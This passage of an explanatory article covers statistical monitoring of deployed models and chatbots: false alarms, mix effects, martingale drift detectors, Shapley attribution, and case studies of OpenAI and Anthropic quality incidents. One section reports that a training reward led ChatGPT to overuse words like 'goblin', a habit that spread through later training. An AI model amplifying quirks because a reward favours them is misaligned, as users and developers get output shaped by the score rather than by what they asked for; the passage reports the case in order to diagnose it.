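Another common version uses the averages of the old and new values in both sums. For the faulty weekend it gives −0.18 and +0.18, which also add up to zero. The version above has the advantage that its within-group part matches the actual number of extra flags, 120 in 100,000.

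The airline can use the same formula. Suppose baggage questions normally make up 25% of its conversations and lead to a complaint 3.2% of the time, against 1.6% for everything else, so the overall complaint rate is usually 2.0%. On Tuesday, baggage questions made up 30% of conversations. At the old rates, this would have raised the overall rate only to 2.08%. Baggage questions would have had to make up 81% of conversations for the change in mix alone to produce Tuesday's 2.9%. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from higher complaint rates within the groups.

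The formula can only account for attributes that someone has recorded. If weekend programmers ask harder questions and nobody has recorded difficulty, the coding rate rises without a fault, and the formula counts the rise as a within-group change. A fault can also produce a large mix part. For example, a router that mislabels coding conversations as general ones would change the shares of both groups.

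### Other sources of false alarms

Long conversations can trigger alarms simply because they contain more parts, and monitors that read a model's activations may flag inputs that are merely unfamiliar.

Readings from neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, because a school holiday or a popular news story lasts more than a day. Suppose the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each further day. The standard deviation of a seven-day mean is then 1.56 times as large as it would be if the days were independent. An engineer who ignores this and sets the threshold at three standard deviations has actually set it at 1.9, so the false-alarm rate is 2.7% instead of 0.13%.

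Groups can also differ in the spread of their scores. Suppose the anomaly scores of coding conversations and other conversations have the same mean, but a standard deviation of 2 for coding and 1 for the rest. With 40% coding traffic, the combined standard deviation is 1.48, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is 4.45 above it. If the scores follow normal distributions, about 520 healthy coding conversations exceed the threshold every day, but only one healthy conversation from the rest does so every four days. The threshold therefore causes many false alarms for coding conversations and misses most faults in the others.

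The judge that scores the replies, whether a classifier, an LLM or a person, makes mistakes of its own. If a share *q* of the replies is bad, and the judge flags a share *s* of the bad replies and *f* of the good ones, the flag rate is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

With *q* = 0.5%, *s* = 80% and *f* = 0.6%, this comes to the chatbot's usual coding rate of 1.0%. If an update to the judge doubles *f* to 1.2%, the flag rate rises to 1.6%, just as it did after the coding fault, even though the chatbot has not changed. To rule this out, the operator can have the judge rescore a fixed set of old replies and compare the new scores with the earlier ones.

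When faults are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is accurate. The share of alarms that are true is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose 10 of the 100,000 conversations contain code that would delete the user's files. A monitor that catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. If a second monitor with the same error rates also had to flag the conversation, about 45% of alarms would be true, but only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently.

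Dividing the traffic into slices multiplies the number of tests. With 200 slices and a daily false-alarm rate of 1% for each, a healthy system produces two false alarms a day on average. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 87%.

### Remedies and their costs

A null test measures the false-alarm rate by comparing a system with itself. The operator splits the traffic at random between two identical copies and applies the usual alarm procedure to the difference, so every alarm is false. At a nominal rate of 1%, 300 comparisons should give about three alarms, and 20 would mean that the threshold is too low. The test needs many comparisons, because even with 300, a monitor with a true rate of 1% would raise no alarms about 5% of the time. A random split also does not reveal false alarms caused by weekends, since both copies receive the same mix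 of traffic on the same day. To find those, the operator has to compare different days on which the system was healthy, and it is harder to be sure that it was.

Fixed test prompts keep the mix of prompts constant. Suppose an old version of the chatbot fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and a new version fails on 120. If the two sets of results came from separate samples of prompts, this difference would be only 1.4 standard deviations. But because both versions answered the same prompts, the engineers can compare the results prompt by prompt, which removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others. Suppose 40 prompts changed from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass. If the versions were equally good, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √60, or 7.7. The observed difference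 of 20 is therefore 2.6 standard deviations.

A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so some results would change even without an update. Running the old version twice, another null test, shows how many. The main drawback of fixed prompts is that they test only the problems their writers thought of, and they resemble live traffic less and less over time.

Separate baselines for each group would catch the coding fault, because the engineers would compare weekend coding conversations with those from earlier weekends. But each group has a smaller sample, so its flag rate varies more by chance. The flag rate for 20,000 coding conversations has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.025 for all weekday traffic. For a slice of 500 it is 0.44 points, so the rate would have to rise from 1.0% to about 2.3% to cross a threshold of three standard deviations.

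If the operator wants to keep a single number, it can weight each day's group rates by a fixed mix. With the weekday shares as weights, the result is 0.64% on a healthy weekend and 0.4 × 1.6% + 0.6 × 0.4% = 0.88% on the faulty one. This standardised rate is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.031 points on a healthy weekend instead of 0.023, because the smaller coding sample gets more weight.

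To limit false alarms across many slices, the operator can divide the permitted rate by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). For 200 slices, a total rate of 1% leaves 0.005% for each, which raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.9 standard deviations. A fault that adds three standard deviations to one slice would then trigger an alarm 19% of the time instead of 75%. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, and its threshold is lower when many slices have changed.

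Repeated checks over time create the same problem. Daily tests with a 1% false-alarm rate have a 97% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, if the days are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a standard statistical bound that was allowed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they calculated it once, but its error rate soon exceeded 10% when they recalculated it as data arrived. They also tried dividing the 10% among the checks. Halving the allowance each time leaves 0.01% for the tenth check, and the bound never tightens as the data accumulate. Shrinking the allowance more slowly avoids this, but the resulting bound was still less precise than one designed for continuous checking.

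### How WATCH separates mild changes from harmful ones

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that engineers can check after every case and that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs. The paper's running example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If a hospital begins to see more young adults, whose risk is easy to predict, nobody needs to act. If it sees many patients older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the model may need retraining.

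The monitor first gives each case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome. It then compares the new case's score *v*ₙ₊₁ with the scores *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ from the baseline and calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of cases at least as strange as the new one:

*p* = [number of *v*ᵢ > *v*ₙ₊₁ + *u* × (number of *v*ᵢ = *v*ₙ₊₁)] / (*n* + 1).

The counts include the new case itself, and *u* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If about 50 of 1,000 baseline cases are stranger than the new one, *p* is about 0.05. As long as the data keep the same distribution, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

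The monitor accumulates evidence as if someone were betting against this. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth and multiplies it after each case by

1 + *ε*(*p* − 0.5).

With *ε* = −1, the gambler bets on small p-values, so *p* = 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and *p* = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When all p-values are equally likely, the average factor is 1 and no strategy makes a profit on average. The wealth is then a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches *c* times its starting value is at most 1/*c*, however often anyone checks. If the distribution never changes, an alarm with a threshold of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would set it off. The actual method spreads the wealth over several strategies because nobody knows in advance which way the p-values will move.

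An ordinary martingale of this kind raises an alarm for any change in the distribution, including a harmless one. Prinster and colleagues therefore give each baseline case a weight proportional to

(how common its input is now) / (how common it was in the baseline).

In the chatbot example, coding falls from 40% to 20% of the traffic, so each coding conversation in the weekday baseline receives a weight of 0.5. Other conversations rise from 60% to 80%, so each receives a weight of 1.33. The weighted baseline then has a flag rate of 0.52%, the rate expected on a healthy weekend. For more complicated inputs, WATCH estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones, and updates the weights as inputs arrive.

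A second martingale monitors only the inputs and decides when the weighting should begin. Together, the two monitors also sort the changes into types.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild input shift, which the weights have corrected |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Input shift too severe for the weights to correct |
| No change | Alarm | The same inputs now lead to different outcomes |

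Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a US survey of medical spending by shifting the sample towards younger and better-educated people. The predictions became more reliable, but the ordinary martingale still raised alarms. The weighted one did not. In tests on corrupted pictures of handwritten digits, the weighted method averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms, compared with 25.4 for the ordinary one. For small photographs with mild corruption, the averages were 12.2 and 34.3. The weighted method missed slightly more changes in both tests, though it missed fewer when the corruption was severe.

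On the medical data, the pair of monitors correctly diagnosed a mild input shift, a severe input shift and a change in outcomes. The paper reports these results as curves averaged over 200 repetitions, which do not show how often a single run would lead to a false isolation. If the inputs and their relation to the outcomes changed together, both monitors would respond and the table would point only to the inputs. The boundary between mild and severe also depends on the classifier that estimates the weights. In one simulation, a simple classifier could not tell old inputs from new ones, and the main monitor raised an alarm. When a small neural network was used instead, the same shift did not trigger an alarm.

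The guarantee on false alarms also has conditions. A new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Earlier versions of the paper claimed the guarantee too broadly, and the authors corrected the claim after finding a counterexample with only three observations. The practical version compares every new case with the same fixed baseline, so the guarantee also requires a baseline large enough to represent normal behaviour accurately.

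### Two other ways to monitor for change

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the error rate directly and ignore any change that does not raise it by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method calculates an upper bound *U* on the model's error rate from baseline data, and a lower bound *L*ₜ on its error rate in use after *t* cases. It raises an alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U* + tolerance.

The lower bound remains valid however often the operator recalculates it. One experiment used altered pictures of digits and a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting or distorting the whole digit consistently caused alarms, although this was arguably the mildest change to a person's eye. In another experiment, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused alarms. People would have had trouble predicting from the pictures alone which changes were harmful.

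Like any overall rate, this method would miss the chatbot's weekend fault unless the operator tracked coding separately. It also averages over the whole period of use, so a late fault can take a long time to show. After 90 days at 0.64% and 10 days at 1.0%, the running rate is still 0.68%. Starting a new test at every moment solves this but requires much more computation.

Prinster and colleagues compared the martingales with error-rate tracking on changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. When both methods limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, the martingales needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the change, and error-rate tracking needed 537 to 803. The choice of guarantee can matter more than the choice of method, because most of this advantage disappeared when both methods only had to limit how often false alarms occurred. On data about bicycle hire,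 the martingales then needed an average of 156 cases and error-rate tracking needed 154.

Both methods need to know the right answers, even if these arrive late. A hospital eventually learns whether a patient had sepsis, but a chatbot's operator may never learn whether a reply was correct. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need the right answers. It places separate monitors on a system's inputs, outputs and selected internal features. Each monitor trains a small neural network to guess which of two samples is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time on average. Each monitor also keeps a score, starting at 1, which is multiplied by 1.46 after a correct guess and by 0.54 after a wrong one. The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 100, which takes at least 13 correct guesses.

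They tested this on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera. Noise in the camera images triggered the input monitor after 15 rounds on average, compared with 38 for an ordinary conformal martingale. A new airport triggered the output monitor after 22 rounds, compared with 63. The right repair depended on the diagnosis. At the new airport, the squared error of the position estimates rose from 0.17 to 0.77. Retraining on recent data reduced it to 0.23, but replacing the camera, the right repair for noisy images, left it at 0.76.

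Most changes eventually set off more than one monitor. In a later test, camera noise triggered the input monitor after 16 rounds and the output monitor after 26. Once both alarms have gone off, knowing which monitors were triggered no longer distinguishes camera noise from a new airport, so Hindy and colleagues rely on which alarm came first. When they changed the brightness of the images, the monitor designed for brightness went off first in 89% of trials and the input monitor in the other 11%. Each monitor's false alarm rate is limited to 1%, so the combined rate for three monitors could be as high as 3%. The paper does not resolve how to combine monitors whose readings are correlated.

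| Method | Needs right answers | Changes it ignores | What an alarm indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| WATCH | Yes | Mild input shifts | A severe input shift or a change in outcomes |
| Error-rate tracking | Yes, possibly late | Any that add less error than the tolerance | A harmful rise in errors, with no location |
| Diagnostic martingales | No | Those outside the monitored features | Which monitored feature changed first |

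### Faults that become part of the baseline

A baseline that adapts to recent data prevents many false alarms, but it can hide a slow fault because the fault's effect gradually becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the chatbot compares each weekday's coding flag rate with the average of the previous 30 weekdays, and a fault raises the rate by 0.002 percentage points a day. After 300 weekdays the rate has risen from 1.0% to 1.6%, as much as in the weekend fault. But the average is never more than about 0.03 points behind, or roughly 0.6 of a day's standard deviation. The monitor would raise an alarm on fewer than one day in a hundred, and each would look like an isolated false alarm. With a fixed baseline, the rise would reach three standard deviations after 75 weekdays. However, a fixed baseline also raises alarms after any lasting but harmless change, until someone resets it.

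Podkopaev and Ramdas found this problem in ordinary conformal martingales, which compare new cases with earlier ones. The martingales consistently detected only sharp changes, and harmful and harmless slow drifts produced similar curves. The evidence for a change could even decline as altered data accumulated among the earlier cases. This is consistent with the fast detection that Prinster and colleagues measured, because their changes were abrupt. WATCH also adds new cases to its baseline until the weighting begins, so a slow fault that leaves the inputs unchanged could still become part of that baseline.

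A fault that was there from the beginning is harder still to identify, because the baseline contains no data without it. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) studied an early-stage system that uses LLMs to check financial documents in several steps. The researchers created documents for 120 fictional companies and ran the system on an error-free set for each. For 100 of the companies, they also ran it on a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total, for a total of 220 runs.

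The system had two known defects. It read every document as an invoice, and the step that should have compared documents received nothing to compare. Boston and colleagues expected the monitors to behave differently on runs with planted errors, but found no distinguishable difference between these and the clean runs. The paper gives no statistical test for this. The standing defects had masked the planted errors. They expect masking to be this complete only when a defect affects every document in the same way. A defect that affected only long documents, for example, would leave errors in short ones detectable.

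They also measured how much the number of findings varied from run to run, using the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| What the monitors compared | Findings per run | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Documents within one run | 45.7 | 0.02 |
| One run with the others | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Documents received with documents processed | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The paper concludes that a monitor's scope determines the type of fault it finds, but the evidence is thin. The variation of 0.02 comes from a single monitor that responded to the invoice defect in every run. Two other monitors that worked within a run fired in only 59 and 9 of the 220 runs, and their counts imply variations of at least 1.7 and 4.8. Low variation therefore seems to reflect a constant defect more than the monitor's scope. The study also covers only one system and synthetic documents, and four of its five authors work for the company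 Reins AI.

Perfectly consistent findings did not always indicate a fault in the system. The monitor with a variation of 0.00 reported missing documents in every run because the test software had counted hidden files as documents, so it expected 20 instead of 10. This counting error produced 220 of the 243 findings that Boston and colleagues' procedure sent to people for investigation.

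## Narrowing the search by dividing the overall score

The airline's engineers now know that a change in the mix of requests explains little of Tuesday's rise. Next, they can split the complaint rate by attributes the airline already records and look for the slice with the extra complaints. This usually takes only a database query and no access to the model's internals. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of such searches, and the results depended heavily on whether the fault correlated with a recorded attribute.

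### The procedure

The engineers first list the recorded attributes, such as software version, platform, feature, time and type of request. They then compare each slice's complaint rate on Tuesday with its own baseline, because a slice can account for a large share of complaints even when there is no fault. Baggage questions, for example, normally make up 25% of conversations and 40% of complaints. On Tuesday they made up 30% of conversations and 61% of complaints.

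| Slice | Conversations on Tuesday | Usual complaint rate | Tuesday's rate | Tuesday's complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage, app | 2,100 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 125 |
| Baggage, website | 900 | 3.2% | 5.9% | 53 |
| Other requests, app | 3,500 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 56 |
| Other requests, website | 3,500 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 56 |

Looking at one attribute at a time can lead engineers to the wrong source of a problem. Passengers ask most of their baggage questions in the app, so the app's overall complaint rate rises from 2.1% to 3.2%, while the website's rises only from 1.9% to 2.5%. Engineers who divided the complaints by platform alone might blame the app. The full table shows that the platform makes no difference for a given type of request.

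The engineers then estimate when the change happened and compare that time with the deployment log. At the usual rate, Tuesday's 3,000 baggage questions would have led to about four complaints an hour. They led to about seven, a difference that could easily be chance in any single hour. Over six hours, the expected numbers are 24 complaints at the usual rate and 44 at Tuesday's rate, so the engineers can date the change to within several hours. The log should include anything that can alter the assistant's behaviour, such as document uploads, new prompts, default settings and traffic routing between servers.

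A match in time is weak evidence at a company that changes its systems often. If the airline makes five changes a week at random times, the chance that an unrelated one falls within a given six-hour window is about 16%. With 50 changes a week, it is 83%. The engineers therefore have to test the leading suspect, here Monday's upload of the baggage policy. They could restore the old files for a random half of baggage conversations for one day. With 1,500 conversations in each half, complaint rates of 5.9% and 3.2% would differ by about 3.6 standard errors. (The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, in this case of the difference.)

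### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These counts showed a change in the model's habits but not its cause, and they did not seem alarming at the time.

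The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a slice that stood out. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, "Nerdy", added instructions telling the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The frequency of mentions per response was therefore

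(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with the Nerdy personality as without it. A fashion for goblins on the internet would probably have spread more evenly.

The instructions explained some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and a reward score determines which kinds of answer it will produce more often. OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words to the same task, so that differences between tasks could not explain differences in score. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

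The slice pointed to the origin of the habit but did not show its full extent, since a third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only with them. If a word becomes twice as common in both groups, the ratio between them is still 78 to 1, so the ratio does not reveal that the habit is spreading.

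OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured answers with creature words, some of these answers became examples for later training, and the model learned the habit from them as well. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found excess mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

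OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's use of creature words fell. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in its coding assistant, Codex. For later training, it removed the reward and filtered out examples containing the words, but it has not given figures for the effect. The evidence that the reward was the cause is therefore the comparison of scores and the parallel rise during training. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, would have been a stronger test.

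The symptom in this investigation was also unusually easy to measure. A program can count the word "goblin" exactly, whereas a complaint that answers have "got worse" could refer to almost anything.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began reporting that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the reports to three faults in the systems that run the models. Two of the faults affected servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

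| Fault | Began | Models affected | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Short requests went to servers configured for very long ones |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or code contained obvious errors |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The model sometimes failed to consider the most probable next token |

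The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. A benchmark would have had trouble detecting it. Suppose the healthy model passes 90% of a 1,000-question test. The score then has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points.

If 0.8% of the test questions went to the wrong servers and every affected answer failed, the score would drop by 0.8% × 90%, or about 0.7 points, which is less than one standard error. The test would need nearly 16,000 questions for the drop to reach three standard errors.

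On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The same calculation gives a drop of 14 points, which the test would easily have detected if it had run on the same servers as customers' requests during that hour. But Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If only one in ten of the affected answers failed, the drop would have been 1.4 points even in the worst hour. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

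Individual users' experiences varied more than the overall figures show. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. The routing error affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults did not affect these platforms. Comparing platforms could therefore have pointed investigators to Anthropic's own service, but it could not have separated the three faults, which were all concentrated there.

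Comparing models was more useful. Sonnet 4 had two confirmed faults and possibly a third, whereas Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler fault. Anthropic first observed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 even after a long investigation. When faults overlap, the best slice to investigate may be one that only one fault affects, even if it accounts for few of the complaints.

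The dates were misleading as well, because a deployment log can show when a fault began to have visible effects without showing when it entered the system. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August because a change in traffic that day exposed more users to a routing error that was already more than three weeks old. Undoing the change would have reduced the complaints but left the error in place. The compiler fault was also older than its visible effects. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been masking a deeper fault.

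### When the model has not changed

A second investigation at Anthropic began in March 2026, after users complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes, this time all in the product around the model. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected, which helped to rule out the models and the servers that run them.

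The first cause was Anthropic's decision on 4 March to reduce the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code requested from the model. It did so because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen, although its own tests had shown slightly worse results at the lower setting. It reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected.

The second was a fault that began on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the model gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices. Users complained about forgetfulness and repetition. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes was a side effect of the same fault. If engineers had divided sessions by whether they had ever been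 idle for more than an hour, this fault would probably have stood out.

Staff did not notice the fault at first because not all of them were using the version customers had. An internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

The third cause was an instruction, added on 16 April, that limited the length of the model's messages. Several weeks of tests beforehand had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April. One bad result among many tests could be chance, but a similar drop in two models makes this less likely. Anthropic says the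 instruction caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so it may not be harmful in every context.

### Sharing out a drop among several causes

Engineers who suspect several changes at once may want to know how much each contributed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the Shapley value to divide the change in a model's average error, or another average score, among changes in the data. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a group's earnings among its members.

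At the airline, baggage questions rose from 25% to 30% of conversations, and the complaint rate in those conversations rose from 3.2% to 5.9%. How much each change adds to the overall complaint rate depends on which one the engineers introduce first in the calculation.

| Order | Added by the change in mix | Added by the higher baggage rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 0.08 points | 0.82 points | 0.90 points |
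| Baggage rate first | 0.22 points | 0.68 points | 0.90 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.15 points | 0.75 points | 0.90 points |

With more than two changes, the Shapley value averages over every possible order. Let *C* be the set of all the changes and let Val(*S*) be the change in the score if only those in a subset *S* had happened. The amount attributed to change *d* is

Attr(*d*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ [Val(*S* ∪ {*d*}) − Val(*S*)] / C(|*C*| − 1, |*S*|),

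where the sum covers every subset *S* that does not contain *d*, |*S*| is the number of changes in *S*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The attributions always add up to the total, and a change that has no effect in any combination receives zero. But *n* changes have 2^*n* subsets, so long lists require approximations.

The engineers have data from before and after the changes, but none in which only some of the changes happened. Zhang and colleagues simulate the missing combinations by reweighting the old cases, much as WATCH does.

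A Shapley value does not predict how much a repair would help. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts an outcome *y* from an input *x* with the formula *φx*, while the outcome really follows *θx* plus noise. The input has mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the error is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. If *μ* changes from *μ*₁ to *μ*₂ and *θ* from *θ*₁ to *θ*₂, the attributions are

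- to the input: ½(*μ*₂² − *μ*₁²)[(*θ*₂ − *φ*)² + (*θ*₁ − *φ*)²],
- to the relation between input and outcome: (*σ*² + ½*μ*₁² + ½*μ*₂²)[(*θ*₂ − *φ*)² − (*θ*₁ − *φ*)²].

For example, with *φ* = 0.9 and *σ*² = 0.5, *μ* might rise from 0 to 2 and *θ* from 1 to 1.4. The change in the input alone would add 0.04 to the error and the change in the relation alone would add 0.12, but together they would add 1.12. The Shapley values are 0.52 for the input and 0.60 for the relation, because the method gives each change half of the 0.96 that arises only when both occur. Yet reversing either change would remove most of the added error, 1.00 for the input or 1.08 for the relation.

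The method also depends on three assumptions. Engineers must know which variables influence which others, and they must have measured all of them. The changes must be independent of one another. Every kind of case in the new data must also occur in the old data, since no weighting can produce a type of request that the baseline does not contain. The first assumption is the most demanding. The same data and drop can lead to different attributions depending on whether *x* influences *y* or *y* influences *x*, and observational data generally can't show which is true. When Zhang and colleagues assumed the wrong direction in a simulation with a single change, the method attributed the drop to two changes.

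They also tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model in the US Midwest with few older patients and applied it in the South, where they used a sample of only 250 patients. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the difference in age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Nobody knows the true share due to age, but the improvement suggests the method had identified a useful place to intervene.

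In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Koebler and colleagues (2024) object that complete knowledge of the causes is unattainable in practice. Their alternative also works when the right answers for new cases are missing. It matches each new case with a similar old one, uses the old case's answer, and divides the estimated change in performance among the inputs. The method suits faults such as a dirty camera lens, which alters a picture but not what it shows. It would be misleading if the right answers had changed.

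### Searching for the group that suffered most

A drop in the average score can hide a much larger drop in a particular group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for such groups in two stages. Users first choose the smallest group and the smallest drop they care about.

The first stage tests whether any group of at least that size has suffered a larger drop. It runs separate tests for changes in the inputs and for changes in the outcomes for the same inputs. To avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a fault, it uses one part of the data to find a suspicious group and another to test it. The second stage tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the drop. It keeps every explanation the data do not rule out, so several wrong explanations may remain when there is little data.

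The simulations again show that a method can detect a problem without locating it accurately. With 8,000 cases from each period, SHIFT detected a harmful change in the inputs 94% of the time but identified the affected group with only 41.9% accuracy. It detected a change in outcomes 56% of the time and identified the group with 73.7% accuracy. Two older tests detected these changes less often.

In one application, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana. Its accuracy was 13.7% lower there on average, and 19.4% lower in a group that made up about half the Louisiana data. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Retraining the model only for this group, with those variables, raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 from retraining it for everyone. The two retrained models' margins of error overlap, so the advantage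 of targeted retraining is uncertain.

A second application found an actual fault. When Singh and colleagues moved a model for predicting unplanned readmissions to another hospital, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in one group. The leading explanation for both kinds of change was the number of emergency visits, which suggested that the variable had a different meaning in the two hospitals. The researchers then found that the hospitals extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected this, the test for harmful changes in the inputs was no longer significant.

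ShapShift explains a change in a model's average prediction rather than in its accuracy, so it does not need to know the correct predictions. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose model begins to approve more loans. The method uses a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that sorts applicants into groups. It then calculates Shapley values for changes in the answers, such as a change in the share of applicants with jobs or in the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000.

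The second share is a conditional probability. Suppose four groups make up 10%, 30%, 40% and 20% of applicants. If an engineer raises the first group to 30% and leaves the others alone, the total is 120%, and the result depends on how the engineer corrects it. Changing the conditional probability of an answer in a decision tree doesn't cause this problem.

For a model that is not a decision tree, ShapShift fits a small tree to its predictions and reports how much of the change the tree leaves unexplained. Bewley and colleagues tested it on 250 differences between US states and years in census data, and the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for every type of model. This figure measures how completely the method accounts for the change in predictions, not whether it has found the cause. In a cancer dataset, for example, it attributed a fall in predicted malignancy largely to an increase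 in samples with a certain feature of the cell nucleus. That increase could have come from different patients or a change in laboratory procedure, and only someone who knew the laboratory could find out which.

ShapShift also requires tabular data with meaningful columns. SHIFT's first stage can work on numerical representations of text, but someone must define the relevant concepts in advance for its second stage. An airline could apply either method to attributes such as platform and request type, but not directly to the text of its conversations.

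### When no slice stands out

Sometimes the records lack the attribute that would isolate the fault. Suppose one of the airline's ten search servers has an outdated copy of the policies, and nobody logs which server handled which conversation. About a tenth of the results for each platform and type of request then come from the faulty server, so complaints rise in every slice. The engineers might wrongly conclude that the fault affects all conversations equally.

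OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, may provide a real example. In October 2025, after complaints about Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the company's investigation had found a combination of changes in behaviour and smaller faults, rather than a single large cause. A developer, Fitch, later described a fault that had been in the released program since 1 October and remained after the investigation. Codex was removing a setting that tells other programs where to find shared code. Those programs often continued to work, but much more slowly. By his account, OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, the day after he reported it. Only some users relied on the setting, so an investigator could have separated their complaints from the rest only by knowing about this dependence.

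Overlapping faults can also make slices look alike. If one fault adds a percentage point to the complaint rate in the app and an unrelated fault adds a point on the website, the two platforms seem to share a single fault. Repeating the comparison after fixing one fault helps, because the remaining complaints are easier to interpret.

Dividing the traffic more finely soon leaves too little data in each group. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations. If the airline's 10,000 daily conversations were spread evenly, each combination would get about ten a day. At the usual rate, that would produce one complaint every five days. A fault that affects only one combination, such as baggage questions in Spanish on an old version of the app, could go unnoticed for months.

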